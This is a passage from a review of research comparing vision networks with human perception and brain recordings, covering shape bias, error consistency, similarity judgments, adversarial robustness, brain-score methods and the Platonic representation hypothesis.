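Text-to-image models made it possible to try something close to what Nguyen and colleagues had suggested in 2014, a classifier that also learns how probable images are. These models learn p(x|y), the probability of an image x given a description y, and Bayes' theorem turns this into a classifier:

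p(y|x) = p(x|y) p(y) / p(x)

If all classes are equally likely beforehand, the best label is the one that makes the image most probable. Jaini, Clark and Geirhos (2023), in *Intriguing Properties of Generative Classifiers*, used this idea with models such as Google's Imagen:

1. Add random noise to the test picture.
2. For each class, have the model reconstruct the picture from the noisy version, guided by a text such as "A bad photo of a dog".
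3. Choose the class whose text gives the best reconstruction.

Imagen had a shape bias of 99%, Stable Diffusion 93% and Parti 92%, all within or close to the range of individual people (92% to 99%). Their errors were also the most human-like of any model at the time.

*Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) gives a reason to expect this. An ordinary classifier can rely on a few sufficient cues, such as a baseball's red stitching, but a generative model has to model the whole image, including the ball's round outline. If this explains Imagen's results, it would also hint that human vision works by modeling how images arise.

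### How much a little blur explains

Wolff, Klein and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models*, found a simpler explanation. Imagen shrinks every picture to 64 by 64 pixels before classifying it, which removes fine detail. To test whether losing that detail was enough, they took OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP with no generative training, and shrank or blurred the test pictures without retraining the model.

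| | κ with people | Shape bias | Accuracy on altered pictures |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People | 0.43 | 96% | 72% |
| ViT-22B | 0.26 | 87% | 80% |
| Imagen | 0.31 | 99% | 71% |
| OpenCLIP, full detail | 0.28 | 60% | 78% |
| OpenCLIP, pictures shrunk to 64 × 64 | 0.35 | 91% | 75% |
| OpenCLIP, pictures blurred | 0.37 | 96% | 72% |

Blurring the pictures made OpenCLIP's errors more human-like than Imagen's and gave it the same shape bias as people. Most of the other models tested also improved. Low resolution can therefore produce the whole effect without generative training, although the experiment doesn't show how Imagen would do with full-resolution pictures.

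Wolff and colleagues argue that the blur works because people in these experiments didn't see the fine detail either. People are not very sensitive to fine patterns, especially when they see a picture for only 200 milliseconds. When the team filtered the pictures using a published measurement of that sensitivity, κ was 0.365, almost the same as with the best blur. This supports Firestone's point that a comparison is unfair if the network receives information that the eye does not pass on. It also means some of the disagreement measured since 2020 came from the input rather than from how networks process it. But even with the blur, half of the gap between Imagen and people remained.

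The team also calculated that the highest κ any model could reach on this benchmark is 0.674, at an accuracy of 67%. The highest possible κ falls toward zero as accuracy approaches 100%, because a model that makes no errors can't share any with people. Wolff and colleagues' belief that a machine with superhuman accuracy must use features people don't use seems too strong, because a network could use the same features and measure them more reliably than someone who has a fifth of a second to look. A low κ is therefore hard to interpret for models that are much more accurate than people.

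### Pictures graded by how hard people find them

Averaging over many kinds of distortion can hide differences, because a setting that barely affects one kind of picture can make another unrecognizable. Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, regraded 14 of the 17 sets by their effect on people. They first converted accuracy a into its logit, ln(a / (1 − a)), which spreads out values near 100%. Then they scored each distortion as

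Δ = (average logit for distorted pictures − average logit for undistorted pictures) / s

where s is the standard deviation for undistorted pictures. The undistorted average was 2.14, or about 89% accuracy, and s was 0.28. If a distortion lowers everyone's accuracy to 70%, a logit of 0.85, its score is about −4.6. The scores fell into four groups, which correspond to almost no effect, a moderate effect, a severe effect, and pictures on which people do no better than chance. The team set the last group aside because nobody's errors on such pictures mean much.

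They compared 31 models with people, using κ and *misclassification agreement*, which measures whether two systems that are both wrong give the same wrong answer. Vision-language models such as CLIP were the most consistently human-like. Convolutional networks were closer to people than transformers were on moderately distorted pictures. For some severe distortions, the convolutional networks' agreement with people nearly vanished and transformers did better, a reversal that an average over all distortions would have hidden.

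No model came close to agreeing with people as much as people agreed with each other. For moderate distortions, though, several models gave the same wrong answers as people almost as often as other people did, so some cues mislead both. At very low contrast, people agreed closely about which pictures were unreadable but hardly at all about what those pictures showed. Only four people saw each condition, so the human baseline is uncertain. The models range from the VGG networks of 2014 to CLIP and BLIP, and do not include the largest recent systems.

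*More Accurate, Less Human* (2026) tests some of those systems on Gestalt grouping, the way separate elements of a picture seem to belong together. The strongest frontier models agreed with people at least as well as people typically agreed with one another, with a κ of 0.54 to 0.59, compared with an average of 0.489 between pairs of the study's ten human observers. Agreement between those pairs ranged from 0.150 to 0.812, so the models still fall within the human range.

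The same paper gives further evidence that accuracy is a poor guide to how closely a model matches people. SigLIP, a relative of CLIP, was more accurate than people, but its correct answers correlated only 0.53 with how easy people found each item. For Claude Opus 4.6, a general-purpose chat model that accepts images, the correlation was 0.81. These results don't overturn those of Xu and colleagues, because grouping is a different task from naming objects, but they show that networks' error patterns don't always differ greatly from people's.

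### Training on judgments of similarity

The category labels used to train a network distinguish dogs from canoes, but they don't indicate that a dog is more like a horse than like a canoe. People can supply that information by picking the odd one out of three pictures. The THINGS dataset contains more than 4.6 million such choices. To get a network's choice, researchers compute the similarity between its representations of each pair of pictures. The picture left out of the most similar pair is the odd one out.

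In 2025 Lukas Muttenthaler and co-workers published a paper in *Nature* on fine-tuning networks with human similarity judgments. In *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment*, Born, Neuhäuser and colleagues (2026) worked with three of those networks, which had originally learned from category labels (ViT), captions (SigLIP) and pictures alone (DINOv2). They describe the fine-tuning as a fixed transformation of each network's representation, so the similarity between two pictures afterwards does not depend on what else is in view.

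People's judgments depend more on context. In the data that Born and colleagues used, participants saw a picture surrounded by eight others and chose the two most like it. The researchers combined the two chosen pictures with each of the six unchosen ones to make six odd-one-out questions, with the central picture as context. In one example, the three pictures showed a dog, a canoe and a horse-drawn cart, and the context was a deer. People left out the canoe, while a model that ignored the deer left out the dog.

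The team's model computes the similarity of pictures i and j in context c as

s(i, j | c) = xᵢᵀ A_c xⱼ

where xᵢ and xⱼ are the two representations and the matrix A_c, which depends on the context picture, changes how much each property counts. As a made-up example, describe each picture by how strongly it shows an animal and a vehicle: dog (1, 0), canoe (0, 1), horse cart (0.6, 0.8). With equal weights, the cart's similarity to the dog is 0.6 and to the canoe 0.8, so the dog is the odd one out. If a deer doubles the weight of "animal" and halves that of "vehicle", the similarities become 1.2 and 0.4, and the canoe is the odd one out.

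Taking context into account raised accuracy on new questions by up to 15% over a model that ignored it. It helped all three networks, with or without fine-tuning on human judgments. With both context and fine-tuning, the three performed almost equally well, despite their different original training. Since A_c only reweights what a network already represents, part of the earlier mismatch with people came from comparing a fixed arrangement of images with human judgments that change with context. This means a network and a person could disagree about the canoe even if they had much the same features.

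### Human-like similarity without human judgments

Fitting a network to people's choices can make it more like people without explaining why people are that way. In *Meta-learning as a principle for human-like visual representations*, Demircan, Binz and colleagues (2026) propose that human representations are arranged to make new tasks easy to learn. A painter may care about an apple's color and a hungry person about whether it is food, so the representation has to keep both properties.

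To test this, the researchers split CLIP's internal activity into many properties, such as "fabric items" or "small animals", and turned each into a task. A transformer saw a short series of pictures, with feedback after each, and had to work out which property the feedback depended on. It received the pictures through one of four existing networks with fixed weights, and learned a linear transformation of that network's representation. The researchers then discarded the rest of the transformer and compared the transformed representation with the original.

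For all four networks, the transformed representations predicted the THINGS choices better than the original ones, and they did better in 11 of 12 comparisons on a second set of odd-one-out questions. They also better matched how people learned a hidden rule for sorting pictures into two categories, but only two of the four networks became better matches for how people learned which pictures earned rewards. The benefit depended on both learning to learn and training on tasks about high-level concepts. A control model that practiced the same tasks without having to work out each one from a few examples usually did worse, as did models whose tasks involved textures and object parts.

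Demircan and colleagues stress that they used no human data for this training. They used no human similarity judgments, but the tasks came from CLIP, which learned from captions written by people, so human concepts entered indirectly. A linear transformation can only bring out properties that the original network already computed. Khaligh-Razavi and Kriegeskorte found something similar in 2014, when reweighting a network's features brought its arrangement of images up to the noise ceiling. In both cases, the networks seem to have contained many of the distinctions people make but weighted them differently.

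### Whether more human-like models resist small changes

If adversarial examples exist because networks use features that people don't, more human-like models should be harder to fool. Xu and colleagues write that alignment with people improves robustness, citing Muttenthaler's work as part of their evidence. But "robustness" can mean either coping with unfamiliar kinds of images or resisting the most damaging small change an attacker can find. The benefits Born and colleagues mention for this line of work, such as better generalization and learning from few examples, are closer to the first meaning.

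Error consistency can't settle whether networks learn the same visual features as humans, because it compares their answers only on fixed sets of pictures. A network could match people on all 17 sets and still call a chair an ostrich when a clear photograph from outside those sets is changed by 1% per pixel. People would recognize the chair in both versions.

The 2021 comparison by Geirhos and colleagues included five ResNet-50s, one with ordinary training and four with adversarial training at perturbation sizes from 0.5 to 5.0. Shape bias rose with each increase in the strength of adversarial training. But the networks also became more vulnerable to ordinary distortions, and rotating images by 90 degrees caused a 50% drop in accuracy. On sketches, their errors still resembled those of other networks more than those of people. Adversarial training therefore made the networks more human-like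 in shape bias but not in these other respects. This agrees with the results of Feather and colleagues on metamers and of Reznik and colleagues on controversial images, who found no significant relation between how robust an adversarially trained network is and how well it matches people.

CLIP makes human-like errors and was among the models closest to people in both 2021 and 2026, but Gupta, Pandya and colleagues still fooled a version of it with scattered changes to a white image.

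Blurring can also make a model's errors more human-like without necessarily making the model safe. The blur that worked best for Wolff and colleagues removes more than 99.9% of the contrast of stripes that repeat every 4 pixels, so it would erase much of the fine speckle in a typical adversarial example. But it keeps about 73% of the contrast of stripes that repeat every 20 pixels. An attacker who knows about the blur can compute gradients through it and use coarser patterns. Elsayed and colleagues attacked networks through a blurring layer in 2018, and their changes to the images still misled other networks.

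Slightly altered pictures can probably still mislead current vision-language models. Many of these models process pictures with an encoder like CLIP's and will inherit its weaknesses unless later training removes them. Even adversarially trained networks remain partly vulnerable. The newest chat models make human-like grouping errors, but this is no evidence that they are immune, because nobody designed those test pictures to fool them.

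## Brain recordings and similarity scores as evidence of shared representation

Researchers can use recordings of brain activity to compare what happens in people and networks before they give an answer, while error patterns cover only the answers themselves. These recordings are the main evidence on whether networks and the brain arrange images in the same way, with the same pictures close together in both. In 2014, networks trained to name objects matched inferior temporal (IT) cortex better than any earlier model had. Researchers measured the match with two kinds of score, both of which are still in use.

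### Predicting a neuron from a network layer

The more common score measures how well a network's activity predicts the brain's. *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026) applied it to 162 networks and the IT cortex of two macaques, which had looked at 22,248 photographs of objects. For each network and each recording site, the procedure is:

1. Run every photograph through the network and summarize its activity as a list of numbers x (50 of them in this study).
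2. Divide the photographs into five parts and set one part aside.
3. On the other four, find the weights w that minimize the sum of (r − w · x)² over the photographs, plus α‖w‖², where r is the site's response.
4. Predict the responses to the photographs set aside, and correlate the predictions with the recordings.
5. Repeat until each part has been set aside once, and average the results.

This is ridge regression. The term α‖w‖² penalizes large weights, so the fit is less likely to follow noise in the recordings. In other studies, researchers skip the summary, fit the thousands of units in a layer directly, try every layer, and report the best one.

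The median noise ceilings for the two monkeys were 0.71 and 0.83, so a correlation of 0.6 would be 85% of the best possible score in the first monkey and 72% in the second.

A layer gets a high score if some weighted sum of its activity rises and falls with the neuron's response, even if no single unit behaves like the neuron. The layer can also compute many features that don't affect the neuron and still score high, because the fit can give those features weights near zero.

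### Comparing tables of dissimilarities

The other measure, *representational similarity analysis*, is the one Khaligh-Razavi and Kriegeskorte used in 2014. It correlates a network layer's table of differences between images with a brain area's table, and doesn't try to match neurons at all. The entry for images i and j can be, for example,

d(i, j) = ‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖²

With n images, each table has n(n − 1)/2 different entries, or 4,560 for the 96 pictures in the 2014 study.

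In its basic form, this measure has no weights to fit, which makes it a stricter test. But each property of an image counts in proportion to how strongly the layer represents it. *Representation Biases* reports that networks represent some features more strongly than others, depending on factors such as how simple the features are or how often they occur in the training data. Two systems could use the same features and still get a low score because the strengths differ. To address this, researchers often fit a linear transformation to the network's activity before computing its table, which makes the test less strict again.

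### High scores from different features

Suppose a site in the brain responds to how round an object's outline is, while a network unit responds to fine, fur-like texture.

| Photograph | Brain site (outline) | Network unit (texture) | Predicted brain response (2 × texture) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dog | 9 | 4.4 | 8.8 |
| Horse | 8 | 4.1 | 8.2 |
| Car | 2 | 0.9 | 1.8 |
| Bus | 1 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
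| Dog, with a faint change to its texture | 9 | 0.9 | 1.8 |

On the four ordinary photographs, the predicted and actual responses correlate at more than 0.99, as do the two tables of differences between pairs. But the brain site and the network unit respond to different properties, which happen to occur together in these photographs. After the faint change, the brain site still responds as it does to a dog, while the network unit responds as it does to the car.

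Testing the fit on new photographs wouldn't reveal the problem if outline and texture also go together in those. *How well do models of visual cortex generalize* notes that researchers often fit and test such models on a single kind of picture, such as photographs of natural objects, so it is unclear how well the predictions extend to other kinds.

McNeal and Ratan Murty (2025), in *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes*, looked for this problem in real models of the human brain. They fitted 14 networks to brain-scanner recordings from four people who had seen the same 1,000 photographs. The recordings came from three areas that respond most to faces, bodies and places respectively. All the networks predicted the responses about equally well. The researchers then searched for small changes to the photographs that would most alter a model's prediction, limiting the size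 of each change, ‖δ‖₂, to 5. In a pilot test, people could not detect changes of that size.

In one case, a barely visible change to a picture of a face pushed the predicted response of the face area far outside its normal range. Shuffled noise of the same strength had little or no effect. Changes designed for one ordinary network had little effect on the others' predictions. Adversarially trained networks were much more stable, and changes made with them transferred better. McNeal and Ratan Murty also tried larger changes. Those made with a robust network to raise the face area's response made pictures look more like faces.

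They did not scan anyone looking at the altered pictures, so they can't say how the brain would have responded. Guo and colleagues found that sites in monkey IT cortex do respond to some changes that people can't see, so a sensitive model isn't necessarily wrong. But when one model predicts a large change and the others predict almost none, the models can't all be right about the brain, even though their scores on ordinary photographs are nearly the same.

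### The case for shared representation

Ten years after the first comparisons, deep networks are still the most accurate models of visual cortex. Ratan Murty, Bashivan and colleagues (2021), in *Computational models of category-selective brain regions*, reported scores above 0.8 for several networks on areas that respond to faces, bodies and places. A trained ResNet-50 did much better than one with random weights that was fitted the same way, so neither the network's design nor the flexibility of the fit can explain the match by itself. Networks trained on varied photographs also did better than networks trained only on faces. *Scaling laws for decoding images from brain activity* (2025) found that features from DINOv2, which learned from pictures alone, also predict electrical and magnetic signals recorded outside the head.

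Simpler models match deep networks at predicting activity in only part of the visual system. The model in *Interpretable weight-space programming builds transparent transformers and brain encoding models* (2026), which computes only features its makers can state, predicted early visual cortex as well as AlexNet did. In the later areas that support object recognition, it scored 0.317, compared with 0.391 for AlexNet and 0.256 for the best of seven older models of this kind. AlexNet learned something from photographs that researchers have not yet been able to write down as features.

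In 2024 Colin Conwell and colleagues published one of the largest comparisons of networks with human visual cortex in *Nature Communications*, involving 1.8 billion regressions according to the title of an earlier version. They found that networks with very different designs and training predicted the brain about equally well. *Higher visual areas act like domain-general filters with strong selectivity* reports that networks trained only to reproduce brain-scanner responses rival the best networks trained on visual tasks at predicting the brain.

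Such ties may arise because all these networks have learned much the same representation, which the brain also has, or because the score is too insensitive to distinguish them. The best evidence for the first explanation is in Chen and Bonner's *Universal dimensions of visual representation* (2025). They examined hundreds of thousands of dimensions, or directions of variation in activity, from networks with different designs, tasks and training data. Some dimensions appeared in nearly all the networks and others in only one, and the shared dimensions best matched human brain activity. Reducing each network to fewer than ten of its most widely shared dimensions had little effect on its similarity to the brain.

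The result is good evidence that networks and the brain have something in common, because if each network had matched the brain through its own accidental combination of features, the shared dimensions should not have mattered more than the others. But if ten dimensions are enough to produce nearly the full score, the score hardly depends on the network's other dimensions, which may be the ones that a small adversarial change exploits.

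### Whether models converge on one representation

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, proposed more broadly that networks trained with different objectives and on different data, even different kinds of data such as pictures and text, are "converging to a shared statistical model of reality in their representation spaces". If that is right, and if brains also model the same reality, more capable networks should become more like brains without anyone aiming for it. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) notes that Huh and colleagues mention the connection to brains only in passing.

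Their main evidence came from 1,024 captioned pictures from Wikipedia. A vision network processed the pictures and a language model processed the captions. For each picture, the researchers listed the ten other pictures with the closest representations. They made the same kind of list for its caption, then counted how many of the ten pictures had their captions on the second list. If two of the ten match, the score for that item is 0.2. Two unrelated representations would score about 0.01. More capable language models scored higher when compared with vision networks.

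Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that some similarity measures rise with a network's size even when the representations being compared are unrelated. One cause is width, the number of units per layer. As width grows and the number of images stays the same, even two sets of random numbers score higher on measures that use all pairs of images at once. The other cause is depth. Researchers usually compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match, so having more layers increases the chance of a high score by luck.

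To correct for both, the team shuffled the captions so that they no longer belonged to their pictures, recomputed the score 200 times in their tests, and took the value τ that only 5% of the shuffled scores exceeded. The corrected score is

max { 0, (s − τ) / (1 − τ) }

where s is the original score. A score of 0.40 with a τ of 0.30 becomes 0.14. For 204 pairs of vision and language models, they then checked how closely similarity tracked the language model's ability. On centered kernel alignment, a measure related to the comparison of dissimilarity tables, the correlation fell from 0.86 to 0.45 after correction. On the nearest-neighbor measure it stayed near 0.85. Models increasingly agreed about which items are neighbors but not about how far apart they are. Gröger and colleagues call this weaker claim the "Aristotelian" hypothesis.

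In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) questioned how closely vision and language models agree. Among 1,024 pictures, a car's nearest neighbor may be any other car, because there is nothing closer. Among millions, its nearest neighbor may be a car in the same pose in the vision network, and a caption about the same make in the language model. When the team enlarged the collection to 15 million items, agreement on the ten nearest neighbors fell from 0.135 to 0.008. They conclude that pictures and text share broad categories but not the finer arrangement within them.

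Part of this fall comes from how agreement is measured. Ten neighbors are the closest 1% of a thousand pictures, but less than a millionth of 15 million. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) makes this point and argues that the rival hypotheses differ because they apply different criteria of similarity. Koepke and colleagues themselves found that agreement held steady when the number of neighbors grew with the collection. Both sides accept that agreement is good at a coarse scale and poor at a fine one, but they differ over whether coarse agreement should be called convergence.

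Koepke and colleagues also found that agreement between two vision networks stayed stable as the collection grew, which matters more for the comparison with human vision. Networks that learn from pictures therefore seem to share a fairly detailed arrangement of them. That makes it more plausible that the brain shares this arrangement too, but doesn't test whether it does, since the networks could resemble one another because of the photographs they trained on.

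Shared design can also produce high scores. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) found a similarity of 0.864 between language models with random weights, but only 0.612 between trained ones. The random-weight models had learned nothing, so their similarity must come from their shared design. This result is for language models, and vision networks may differ.

Some of the criticism is philosophical. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) objects that Huh and colleagues never clearly say what the networks are converging to, because a probability distribution over events in the world isn't itself a representation. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that similar internal structure isn't enough to show that two systems represent the same thing. In the invented example of the dog and the car, for instance, the brain site and the network unit had the same structure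 across four photographs, but the site represented outline and the unit represented texture.

### Whether a good prediction is an explanation

Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues made a similar criticism of brain scores in 2022, in *Deep problems with neural network models of human vision*, published in *Behavioral and Brain Sciences*. They argue that the usual collections of images and brain recordings don't test which features produce a good prediction, so a network that has little in common with biological vision can still score well. They want experiments that vary one property at a time. In the invented example, a picture of a furry bus would be enough for such an experiment. They also claim that deep networks explain almost none of the findings of psychological research on vision.

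James DiCarlo, Daniel Yamins and others involved in Brain-Score, a public ranking of networks by how well they match brains and behavior, replied that the critics had offered no better model. They want to add new experiments to a common set of tests used on every model. In another reply, Tal Golan and colleagues argued that deep networks are a language for stating many hypotheses, so the failure of some networks is a reason to build others. Bowers and colleagues answered that they too expect networks to be important for modeling vision, but they still disagreed about how to judge them.

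The replies are a good defense of using networks to study vision. They do less to defend inferring shared features from a high score, which is what the critics mainly disputed. The critics' objection that outline and texture occur together in photographs does not depend on having a better model.

Wichmann and Geirhos draw a related distinction between statistical models, which only have to produce the right output for each input, and mechanistic models, which explain the output through parts with known functions. They consider deep networks statistical models at best for now, because nobody understands well enough what the networks compute. They also concede that vision may be too complex for any model that is both simple and accurate.

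### Better classifiers, worse predictions

Higher accuracy has not always brought networks closer to the brain, as measured by brain scores. For some years the best classifiers also had the highest scores, but *Performance-optimized deep neural networks are evolving into worse models* (Linsley, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2023) found that the trend had reversed. On three sets of IT recordings from the Brain-Score website, newer networks with higher ImageNet accuracy predicted the responses less well.

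The team then tested 135 networks on recordings that map which parts of a picture each neuron responds to, made by showing two monkeys each picture many times in different positions. The neurons responded strongly to faces, other objects and things that usually accompany faces. The most accurate networks' best-fitting units often responded to the background instead. Transformers, larger training sets, training without labels and adversarial training did not solve this problem. Networks trained to rely on the parts of a picture that people consider important did better than all the others.

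These maps cover only 14 pictures per monkey, and the neurons came from areas chosen for their response to faces. *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* (Linsley, Feng and Serre, 2025) adds broader evidence. It places the turning point on Brain-Score at about 70% ImageNet accuracy, where the best networks explained roughly half of the variation in neurons' responses. In a separate comparison, EVA-02, a 2023 network that outperforms people on relabeled ImageNet pictures, matched IT cortex no better than a small network from 2019.

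They also asked people to mark the parts of a picture that matter for recognizing the object, and compared these marks with the pixels that most affected each network's answer. An adversarially trained ResNet-50 agreed most with people, and agreement fell steeply among more accurate networks. Adversarial training helped on this test, although it had not helped to predict IT cortex in 2023.

The reversal seems to conflict with the finding that very different networks predict the brain about equally well, but the studies used different data. Conwell and colleagues used brain-scanner recordings from people, in which each measurement pools many neurons, while Linsley and colleagues used electrodes in monkeys. Linsley and colleagues also drew their trend through the best-scoring networks at each level of accuracy, and a decline among those networks is compatible with small differences among most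 of the others. Either way, the rising accuracy that encouraged researchers in 2014 no longer brings a closer match to the brain.

### When the best-scoring model is the wrong one

Avitan and Golan (2025), in *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, tested whether a score with a fitted transformation can identify the right model when researchers know which one is right. They used the odd-one-out choices from the THINGS dataset and twenty vision networks:

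1. Fit a linear transformation to each network so that it predicts people's choices as well as possible.
2. Add randomness until the network's choices are as variable as people's.
3. Pick one network and have it generate a large set of artificial choices.
4. Fit all twenty networks to those choices from scratch, including the one that generated them.
5. Check which network best predicts artificial choices that it was not fitted to.

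If the method worked perfectly, it would always pick the network that generated the choices. A random pick would be right 5% of the time.

| Artificial choices used for fitting | How often the right network won |
| --- | --- |
| A few thousand | Less than 20% |
| 100,000 | Less than 50% |
| 4.2 million | Less than 80% |

The errors were systematic. A version of CLIP built on a ResNet-50 was often picked as the source when another network had generated the data. Reducing every network to 500 dimensions, so that each had the same number of weights to fit, didn't help. With thirty networks instead of twenty, the success rate leveled off near 70%. Even on the easier task of telling whether the source network had learned from labels, captions or pictures alone, the answer was right only 73.7% of the time.

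The fitted transformation causes much of this. Networks whose arrangement of images had to change a lot to match people were the hardest to identify afterwards, because the fit had removed much of what distinguished them. With less flexible fits, the right network was identified more often, but all the networks predicted people's actual choices less well. Researchers therefore have to trade accurate predictions against the ability to tell models apart.

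The experiment simulated choices, not neural recordings, and Avitan and Golan say the problem could be more or less severe for the brain. They cite a 2023 study by Yena Han and colleagues that used one network's activity in place of a brain's. Even with noise-free data, linear regression correctly identified most but not all of the networks. Real comparisons are harder because the data are noisy and the brain itself is never among the candidate models.

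Requiring a high score still rules out models that predict poorly, but small differences in score don't justify choosing between the leading networks. Avitan and Golan recommend less flexible fits and images designed to make models disagree, such as controversial stimuli. *Modeling Visual Cortex with Layerwise Multiscale Manifold Capacity Maximization* (2026) restricts the fit to a few units of the network at a time. Under this restriction, networks differed in V2, an early visual area, mainly in how much their few best units could predict. A fit that can use every unit tends to hide such differences.

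### Which kind of sameness the scores can establish

Neither measure uses labels, so the scores can't establish that networks and people give the same answers. A network can also name objects better than people and still predict responses in IT cortex no better than a much weaker classifier.

Scores from ordinary photographs also cannot establish that a network and a brain share the same sensitivities and invariances, because that claim covers every possible change to an image. Recordings of responses to altered or synthesized pictures can test the claim. In Prince and colleagues' experiment on macaques, such recordings distinguished between two networks that had predicted responses to photographs about equally well.

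The scores can be evidence that networks and the brain arrange images similarly, but only for the pictures and level of detail tested. Comparing tables without any fitting gives the most direct evidence, provided that researchers correct for chance. A fitted linear map supports a weaker conclusion, that a weighted sum of the network's activations can reproduce the brain's responses. On present evidence, networks and the brain share at least a few broad dimensions along which photographs vary. It is much less certain that they also share the finer arrangement.
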